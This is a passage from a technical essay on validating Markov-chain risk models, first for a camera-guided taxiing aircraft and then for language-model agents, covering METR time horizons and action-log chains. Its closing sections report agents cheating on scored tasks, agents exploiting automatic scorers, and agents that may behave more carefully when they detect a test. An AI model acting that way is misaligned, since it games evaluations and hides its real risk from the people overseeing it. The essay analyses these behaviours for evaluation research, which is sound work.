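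The merged chain's error depends on what it is used to predict. For an aircraft that starts near the centre, the chain gives a 0.52 risk of leaving within 30 steps, close to the true risk of 0.53. The true risk of leaving within three steps is 0.31 for an aircraft drifting outwards and 0.008 for one that is returning, but the chain gives 0.22 for both. It could therefore be good enough to forecast risk before deployment but useless as a warning during operation.

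Chemists have the same problem when they reduce the simulated motion of a molecule to a chain of a few shapes. The simulation is Markov, because the present state is enough to generate the next one. *Markov state models revisited* (2026) explains that grouping the states into clusters breaks this property at short time steps.

### What the repairs cost

Adding the missing variable, here the direction of drift, completely fixes the model in the example. However, it requires traces that record the direction, and it splits the off-centre data in two, so the margin of error for each probability grows by a factor of about 1.4.

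If they do not, the engineer can lengthen the memory, so that the next state depends on the last two or more states. An aircraft that has just moved off centre must be drifting outwards, and the model with longer memory correctly estimates its risk as 0.2. But if the aircraft was already off centre one step earlier, the estimate is 0.057, because five in seven such aircraft are returning. This is too low for those still drifting outwards, so the longer memory only partly fixes the model.

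A hidden state can represent something that nobody can observe. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives the example of a car whose sensor recognises a dry road but cannot distinguish ice from being off the road. After the readings "dry, icy", the chance that the car is off the road is 1/10. After "dry, icy, icy", it is 13/22 (about 0.59), although the latest reading is the same.

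A chain with C states and a memory of k steps has (C − 1)Cᵏ free probabilities. For nine position cells, the repairs compare as follows.

| What the next state depends on | Free probabilities |
|---|---|
| Present cell | 72 |
| Present cell and recorded direction (outwards or returning) | 306 |
| Present cell and hidden direction | 306, estimated from fractions of visits |
| Last two cells | 648 |
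| Last three cells | 5,832 |

The aircraft's limited speed rules out many of these transitions, but their number still grows steeply with memory. A model with a hidden direction has no more probabilities than one with a recorded direction, but it is estimated from fractions of visits, which each carry less information than a whole visit.

Chemists often use a longer time step instead, which gives the hidden details time to fade. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) warns that this leaves fewer independent segments to learn from. For example, 55 minutes of taxiing contains 10,000 steps of 0.33 s but only 1,650 of 2 s. A longer step also skips over fast behaviour. An aircraft could pass the 2 m limit and come back between two steps.

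### Does the previous state still matter?

An engineer can test for memory by comparing how well chains with shorter and longer memories explain the traces. The likelihood of a trace is the probability that the chain would produce it. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, gives it as

L = probability of the first state × product of the probabilities of all later transitions

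Giving a model a longer memory never lowers the likelihood on the data used for fitting, even when the data have no memory. Singer, Helic and colleagues (2014) demonstrated this in *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* with random clicks among 26 states. The likelihood rose with every extra step of memory.

A likelihood-ratio test allows for this by comparing

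2 × (ln L with longer memory − ln L with shorter memory)

with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra probabilities. Suppose the traces contain 1,000 off-centre steps. In 300 of them the aircraft had just moved off centre, and 60 of these ended off the runway. In the other 700 it had been off centre for longer, and 40 ended off the runway. If we count only whether the aircraft leaves, the longer memory adds one probability and the statistic is 43.3. The 5% threshold is 3.84, so the memoryless model clearly fails.

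Information criteria instead charge a fixed price for each probability. *Optimal choice of word length when comparing two Markov sequences* gives the two usual ones, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria. With p free probabilities and n recorded steps, they are approximately

AIC = −2 ln L + 2p

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

and the model with the lower value wins. With only 100 off-centre steps in the same proportions, the longer memory improves the first term by 4.33. The extra probability costs 2 under AIC and 4.6 under BIC, so AIC favours the longer memory and BIC does not.

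A test can fail to detect memory because there is too little data. For visits to individual web pages, Singer and colleagues found that all their methods favoured chains with a memory of at most one step, because there were so many pages and so few visits to each. After they grouped the pages into topics, the best chains had a memory of two or three steps. Grouping may have created some of this memory, as in the runway example, but it also left more data per state, which makes existing memory easier to detect.

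It is also better to test dangerous states separately. Extending the memory of the whole nine-cell chain from one step to two adds 576 probabilities. With 37,000 recorded steps, this raises the BIC penalty by about 6,060, so a gain of 43 from the off-centre states could not offset it.

### Comparing several steps at once

The Chapman–Kolmogorov test, which *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (2026) names as a way to validate these models, needs no longer-memory chain for comparison. The engineer fits a transition matrix T to steps of length τ, then checks whether

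T(kτ) ≈ T(τ)ᵏ

The k-step transition matrix can be estimated by counting where the system was k steps later, or by raising the fitted one-step matrix to the kth power. *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems* (2022) explains that the two should agree, apart from numerical error, if the process is a Markov chain. In practice they also differ by sampling error.

In the merged runway model, an off-centre aircraft leaves in the first step with probability 0.1, or stays off centre and leaves in the second, so the two-step risk is

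0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17

After two steps, the model puts the aircraft off centre with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.51. The three-step risk is therefore 0.17 + 0.51 × 0.1 = 0.221. In the true process, half of the off-centre aircraft start out drifting, and only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the total are still drifting after one step. The true two-step risk is

0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14

| Steps ahead | Merged model | Long-run observed frequency |
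|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The first row agrees because the engineer fitted the model to it. With 1,000 independent off-centre starts, the three-step frequency has a standard error of about 0.012, and the gap of 0.06 is five times as large. With 50 starts, the gap is barely larger than the standard error, and the test would usually miss it. The engineer must also compare each row separately, because the near-centre forecasts were almost right and including them in an average would shrink the gap.

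Chemists often plot a related quantity, the implied time scale −τ/ln λ, against the step length τ. The eigenvalue λ is the share of a disturbance that survives one step. If λ is 0.9 for steps of 0.33 s, the time scale is 3.1 s. Doubling the step should give a λ of 0.81 and the same time scale. If λ is 0.87, the time scale rises to 4.7 s, a sign that the shorter step left out some memory. *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields* (2025) takes the step length at which the curve levels off as the shortest acceptable one. For a hidden Markov model, *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (2013) suggests fitting at one step length and checking the time scales that the model predicts at longer steps.

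### Calibrated but uninformative

Engineers should also score forecasts on whole runs that they did not use for fitting, since neighbouring frames within a run are near-copies. *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes and treatment efficacy* similarly held out a whole laboratory mouse. The researchers fitted chains with memories of zero to three steps to all the other mice, then computed the likelihood of the held-out mouse's behaviour.

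A calibration curve compares forecast probabilities with observed frequencies. The engineer takes all the held-out steps with a forecast near 0.1, finds the share that ended off the runway, and repeats this for other forecast values. The merged model is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the aircraft to which it gives a 0.1 probability of leaving the runway do leave it. Calibration therefore cannot reveal that the model has mixed two groups.

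A proper scoring rule can, provided there is a better model to compare. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the aircraft leaves and 0 if it stays, and lower scores are better. For off-centre aircraft, the merged model scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090. A model that knows the direction scores 0.16 for those drifting outwards and 0 for those returning, an average of 0.080. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is infinite if something happens to which the model gave a probability of zero.

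A model can score well on average over all steps and still be badly wrong about the dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 held-out steps begin with the aircraft drifting outwards near the runway's edge, and 20 of these end off the runway. One model gives the correct risk of 0.2 for those 100 steps, and another gives 0.05. Both correctly give zero for the rest. If the most probable outcome counts as the prediction, both models predict "stays on the runway" every time and are right in 99.8% of steps. Their overall Brier scores are also close, at 0.0016 and 0.0018. But for the 100 steps near the edge, the second model predicts 5 departures when there were 20.

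The engineer should therefore report results for dangerous states separately and, in a simulator, start extra runs there. Skurka and colleagues found that, in rarely visited regions, plain counting gave some high-risk sequences low risk estimates. Falsification, a search for runs that fail, can help find such regions. *Algorithms for Validation*, a forthcoming textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026), includes falsification among its sampling methods and also covers estimating failure probabilities, computing reachable states and monitoring a system while it runs. If a search finds a failure that is impossible under the model, the model is wrong, even if its average score is good.

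### Do the intervals contain the truth?

If a model gives intervals, the engineer needs to check their coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. The engineer can repeat the whole fitting procedure on fresh data from a known model and count how many intervals contain the true value. Suppose the nominal level is 95%, but only 90 of 100 independent intervals do. If coverage really were 95%, a count of 90 or lower would occur about 3% of the time.

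The true probabilities for a real aircraft are unknown, so the engineer has only frequencies from held-out runs, which have their own sampling errors. If the held-out set is as large as the fitting set, a correct 95% interval contains the held-out frequency only about 83% of the time, and an engineer who expected 95% would reject a sound method.

Overall coverage also hides errors in rare states. If 48 of 50 intervals contain the truth, coverage is 96%, but the other two may belong to the cells nearest the runway's edge. Coverage also ignores width, so an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the truth but is useless. An interval score counts both width and misses. For a 95% interval, it is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the truth, and lower is again better. An interval from 0.04 to 0.06 scores 0.02 if the truth is 0.05 and 0.42 if it is 0.07.

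For the same reason, passing an interval test is weak evidence that a model is right. *The Bayesian Validation Metric* shows two models that a test based on 95% confidence intervals rates as equally valid, although one matches the distribution of the data visibly better.

### Testing a simulator against itself

All of these tests compare the model with data, so they can only be as good as the source of the data. *Model validation and prediction* (Roy, 2013) reserves "validation" for comparing a model's outputs with experimental measurements. Checking a model against more runs from the simulator that supplied its training data shows whether the model reproduces the simulator, but it is not validation by that definition.

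Suppose a network misreads 5% of simulated images and 15% of real ones, because the simulator leaves out dirt on the lens. A model fitted to simulated runs will have the 5% error rate. A hundred thousand more simulated images will confirm that rate, and the model can pass every test above. Sixty independent real images would be more useful. If the network misread nine of them, the engineer would have good reason to doubt the 5% rate, because the probability of nine or more misreadings at that rate is only about 0.3%.

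Much of the evidence for the models in earlier sections has this limitation. Asaadi and colleagues took the data for building and validating their model from the same flight simulator. Skurka and colleagues tested their monitors on sequences from the same benchmark models that supplied the training runs. Van der Maas and Junges can prove a monitor correct on 10²² different sequences of observations, but only in the sense that it agrees with a given hidden Markov model, so a proven monitor is still wrong if that model is wrong.

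A second simulator helps if it differs from the first in the relevant way, but both may omit the same real-world condition, such as dirt. Only real runs can settle whether the model is wrong, and the number needed depends on the model's purpose. The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* defines validation as judging whether the real quantity lies within a tolerance of the model's prediction, with the tolerance set by the model's intended use. An error of 0.01 in a predicted probability hardly matters to a rule that stops the aircraft at a risk of 30%, but it makes the model worthless for a target of one departure in a million operations.

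### When conditions change on the runway

A model that passed its tests last month may be wrong today because of new weather, new paint or a scratched lens. The first defence is to define the operational design domain, which CPS-VO's *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* describes as the conditions in which using the learned component does not endanger the system. The aircraft must be able to check these conditions itself. It can easily enforce a rule against taxiing after 2:30 pm by reading a clock, but it needs a detector to enforce a rule against taxiing where shadows are confusing.

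One kind of detector measures how far each image is from the training images. Another looks for sequences that would be improbable under the model. The true position is hidden, so the second kind has to use something the aircraft can observe, such as a jump between successive estimates that is larger than the aircraft could have moved. Suppose the model predicts such jumps in 5% of steps, or 9 in a minute of 180 steps, and the detector raises an alarm when it counts 20 in a minute. If the jumps are independent, a false alarm occurs about once in 1,300 minutes. If conditions change and the rate rises to 15%, the detector raises an alarm within the minute about 95% of the time.

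Real errors come in clusters, so false alarms would be more common than this. A detector that takes a minute can protect later runs but may also be too late for the present one. At 5 m/s, an aircraft with a heading error of 3 degrees drifts 2 m in under eight seconds. The detector would also miss a shadow that moves every estimate 0.4 m towards the centreline, since successive estimates would still be consistent. Detecting this shift takes a sensor with different weaknesses, such as GPS.

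The taxiing studies offer only limited evidence on such detectors. Fog and evening light raised the uncertainty of Asaadi and colleagues' 2019 error model, but these conditions were very different from the noon images it was trained on. Păsăreanu and colleagues' check on neuron activity still accepted many images that the network misread.

Skurka and colleagues built an interval monitor that was cautious in nearly all their tests, but they did not test it under changed conditions. If a change moved the true probabilities outside the monitor's intervals, it would no longer be guaranteed to be cautious.

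After an alarm, the model should stop using probabilities that no longer apply. It can widen its intervals to cover the worst conditions for which there are data. In Watson and colleagues' taxiing example, a system that can't tell whether the light is good would have to replace a risk of 0.030 over two scenarios with a range that reaches 0.551. Giving every position the same probability is another way to represent ignorance, but in Asaadi and colleagues' model it left the risk below the alarm threshold. The alarm should therefore trigger a response without waiting for the calculated risk to rise.

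If the widened risk is too high, the aircraft can hand over to a backup or stop. A backup that uses the same camera may be wrong for the same reason, and a human pilot needs time to take control. Stopping is the simplest response for an aircraft taxiing slowly, provided nothing is coming up behind it. An aircraft on its final approach cannot stop and has to abandon the landing and climb away, so its detector must give the alarm while there is still room to do so.

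## How are AI software agents modelled when there are no equations of motion?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model picks an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and picks the next action. The taxiing aircraft runs in a similar loop, but physics limits how far it can move in one step. At 5 m/s, it cannot get from the centreline to the runway's edge in a third of a second. An agent has no such limit and can delete a project's files at any step. Anyone building a stochastic model of an agent has only traces and judgement to work from.

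### Success against human time

The best-known model ignores the individual steps. The research organisation METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR gives an agent a set of tasks, mostly in software, records which attempts succeed, and compares the results with the time a skilled human needs for each task. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t is modelled as

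1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The curve passes through one half at t = h, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. A larger β makes success fall more steeply with task length. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR typically runs an agent eight times on each task and fits h and β separately for each agent.

Researchers estimate the human time for a task if nobody has completed it under timed conditions. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only five have measured times. METR's own check suggests that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

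An agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human five hours, however long the agent itself takes. METR (2026) warns that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can work independently.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler model with a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure in every minute of human time. The probability of success is then

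2^(−t/h)

so it halves with each further h. This is a Markov chain with two states, working and failed. It would arise if a task were a long series of subtasks, each with the same independent chance of ending the attempt. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this gives 19 minutes. METR's value was 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

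The constant-hazard prediction was less accurate for a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5. On the first version of the suite, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR reported 27. The two reported horizons imply a β of about 0.58, and the constant-hazard model and the model with this β differ even more at higher success rates.

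| Success rate | Longest task with a constant hazard | Longest task on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

METR took both values from its fitted curve, so the 27 minutes does not come from an observed success rate on 27-minute tasks. The fit at that time also penalised steep slopes, which lowered 80% horizons in general. METR later removed the penalty as a mistake. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. The gap between 93 and 27 is therefore weaker evidence against a constant hazard than it appears.

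Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting Weibull curves, which let the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on. The fitted hazard fell for every model, and fell faster for humans. Ord changed his mind in February 2026, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably declines, but he is still puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose Weibull shape was much like that of other models. The Weibull and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. We can't tell from the data which is right, so a 99% horizon from either is unreliable.

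### Does the hazard really fall?

A falling hazard curve can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour, the other half have a half-life of ten hours, and the hazard is constant in each task. The overall success rate drops from 100% to 72% over the first hour of task length, a relative loss of 28%. Between nine and ten hours it drops from 26.9% to 25.0%, a relative loss of 7%, because the long tasks that still succeed are nearly all of the easier kind. The hazard seems to fall although it is constant in every task. The merged off-centre state in the runway model had the same problem.

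Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any METR curve with a β of at most 1 could come from tasks with constant or even rising hazards. No amount of data on the curve alone can distinguish these cases.

Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes within a task. If each task has a constant hazard and its runs are independent, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the mixed example, both probabilities are 0.56. Two short runs are more likely to both succeed than one long run is to succeed if the hazard rises within a task, and less likely if it falls.

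Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the first suite, the hazard appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models. In the larger suite, it appeared to rise for nine of the ten strongest, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Runs that share a fault, such as a broken server, can also make the hazard seem to rise. Even a real rise might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans. Separating these explanations would take experiments with the same task at several lengths.

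Human time may also be a poor scale for difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how difficulty grows with human time, and finds that it hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The paper's estimates also predicted held-out results better.

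### Twelve hours or five?

METR's March 2026 analysis shows how much the modelling choices matter for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
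| Leave out public tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, the better record in the second row produces a shorter 50% horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which keeps it above 50% for longer. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon shrinks while the 80% horizon almost doubles.

The noise correction is very uncertain because it adds extra noise to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to no noise. METR notes that most reasonable alternatives stay inside its confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. When METR held out whole families of similar tasks, a curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, apparently because fitting a separate slope for each model added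 more noise than information.

### When the agent cheats

The measured time horizon also depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. R&D World reports that counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

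How cheating runs are labelled can have a large effect on the estimated horizon. Suppose that in eight runs an agent succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats twice. Its success rate is 3/8 if cheating counts as failure, 5/8 if it counts as success, and 3/6 if those runs are left out. Counting cheating as success rather than failure multiplies the odds of success by 2.8. If the odds grow by that factor at every task length, the horizon is multiplied by 2.8^(1/β), which is almost six when β is 0.58.

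The right label for cheating depends on the question. A customer who wants working software should count it as failure. Someone assessing risk may be most interested in the cheating itself, which would be hidden under either "success" or "failure". A model with cheating as a third outcome would keep that information.

The Sol result also came from a suite that could measure little further improvement. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

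### Markov chains from action logs

Detecting that a particular run is going wrong requires a model of the agent's steps, which time horizons do not provide. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) fits Markov chains to twelve public sets of agent traces, covering tasks such as fixing code, using websites and serving customers. The state is the agent's last recorded activity, such as "search" or "edit", and the chains have between 7 and 43 states. The transition probabilities are estimated by counting how often each activity follows another, after adding one to each count.

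The chains predict the next activity fairly well. Across five of the data sets, the average uncertainty was 0.93 bits for the chain, compared with 2.44 bits for a model that used only the frequency of each activity. This is equivalent to choosing between about two equally likely activities instead of more than five.

Cho and colleagues also used the chains to predict failure, by giving a classifier features such as how often a run visited each state and how surprising its transitions were. They measured accuracy as the chance that a failing run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.94 on telecoms customer service and 0.80 on SWE-agent, a program that fixes bugs. But those scores use the whole trace, which is available only after the run ends, too late to intervene. About a quarter of the way through a SWE-agent run, the classifier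 scored 0.66.

They also built a simple monitor that flags runs that loop. It flagged 95.5% of failing SWE-agent runs, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged did fail, only slightly above the 84.3% failure rate across all runs. These figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 84% of the successful runs, so an operator who stopped every flagged run would lose most of the agent's useful work.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) instead defines states with a clustering algorithm, which groups steps by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code. Two further states, success and failure, end the run. The fitted chain can then be used to answer questions about longer runs. For example, if an agent has only one state besides success and failure, and at each step succeeds with probability 0.06 and fails with probability 0.04, its chance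 of success is 0.39 within 10 steps, 0.53 within 20, and 0.60 with no limit.

Tran-Truong and Le fitted Markov chains to 200 traces from each of seven simulated agents, then predicted the share of another 200 that would succeed by each step. The largest error was 0.053. But they generated all the traces from Markov chains, so the result shows that the method can recover a chain when there is one, not that real agents behave like one.

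*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) used similar chains to describe agents on simulated social platforms, and included only states with at least 20 visits. Twenty visits may be enough to describe typical behaviour, but not to estimate risk. If 10 of 20 visits lead to the same next action, the exact 95% confidence interval for that action's probability runs from 0.27 to 0.73.

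### What the last action leaves out

A language model's next action can depend on everything in its working text, including an error message from fifty steps ago. The whole text would make a perfect Markov state, but hardly any text occurs twice, so transition probabilities could not be estimated by counting. Keeping only the last few actions also soon becomes impractical, because a chain with 25 states and a memory of seven steps has about 146 billion free probabilities. Cho and colleagues avoided this by using a regression on the last seven activities, which reduced the average uncertainty from 0.93 to 0.73 bits. But extending the memory used for the surprise features to two steps made failure prediction slightly worse.

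A model's state is often more useful if it includes one relevant fact about the agent's past. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests requirements such as a probability below 0.01 that an agent accesses data without first authenticating. The last action alone doesn't show whether the agent has logged in, because it may have done so much earlier. Adding a yes-or-no variable for "has logged in" to the state fixes this and at most doubles the number of states.

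*ProbGuard* (2025), the only study in the survey's collection that treats safety probabilistically, also builds its chain from simplified states. It gives a non-zero probability only to transitions that make sense. In a hypothetical case, "logged out" could change to "logged in", but "file deleted" could not change to "file unchanged". These rules partly substitute for equations of motion, which limit how an aircraft's state can change.

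An engineer who mainly wants to know when an event will happen can model the hazard at each step directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends its episode. It uses a logistic regression with a separate baseline risk for each of up to 20 steps, adjusted for the experimental conditions. This method doesn't require a list of states or assume a constant hazard, but it can still mix easy and hard cases, as METR's curve does.

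### New models and old traces

AI companies replace their language models every few months, whereas an aircraft maker can keep a neural network unchanged for years. METR notes that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its first paper. Each new estimate takes about 1,800 runs (228 tasks with eight attempts each), and METR sometimes skips a release.

Parts of an old chain may still be usable after the language model is updated. Cho and colleagues built one chain from the customer-service traces of four language models, and it could reproduce the activity sequences of each, but this is a weak test because the chain was built from all four. Their failure predictors provide better evidence, with scores that averaged 0.88 on the model a predictor came from and 0.79 on another model. The tools and the task therefore seem to determine much of the chain's structure, while the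 probabilities depend more on the language model. An engineer could keep the list of states and collect new counts, giving the old counts little weight.

### Behaviour under test

Test traces may also be unrepresentative of ordinary work. Ord points out that METR's tasks have automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents and few limits on resources. Ordinary work often differs in all three ways. An agent that learns to exploit an automatic scorer may find nothing similar to exploit at work, or it may find a loophole that wasn't in the tests.

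An agent may also find signs in its instructions or files that a run is a test. If it then behaves more carefully, the test traces will understate the risk. Suppose 3,000 independent test runs contain no serious incident. By the 3/n rule, the incident rate under test is probably below 0.001, but the rate in real use could be much higher. Adding a hidden variable for "the agent treats this run as a test" does not help if the agent treated every recorded run as a test. To estimate the rate in real use, an engineer needs logs from real use, or tests that the agent cannot distinguish from it.
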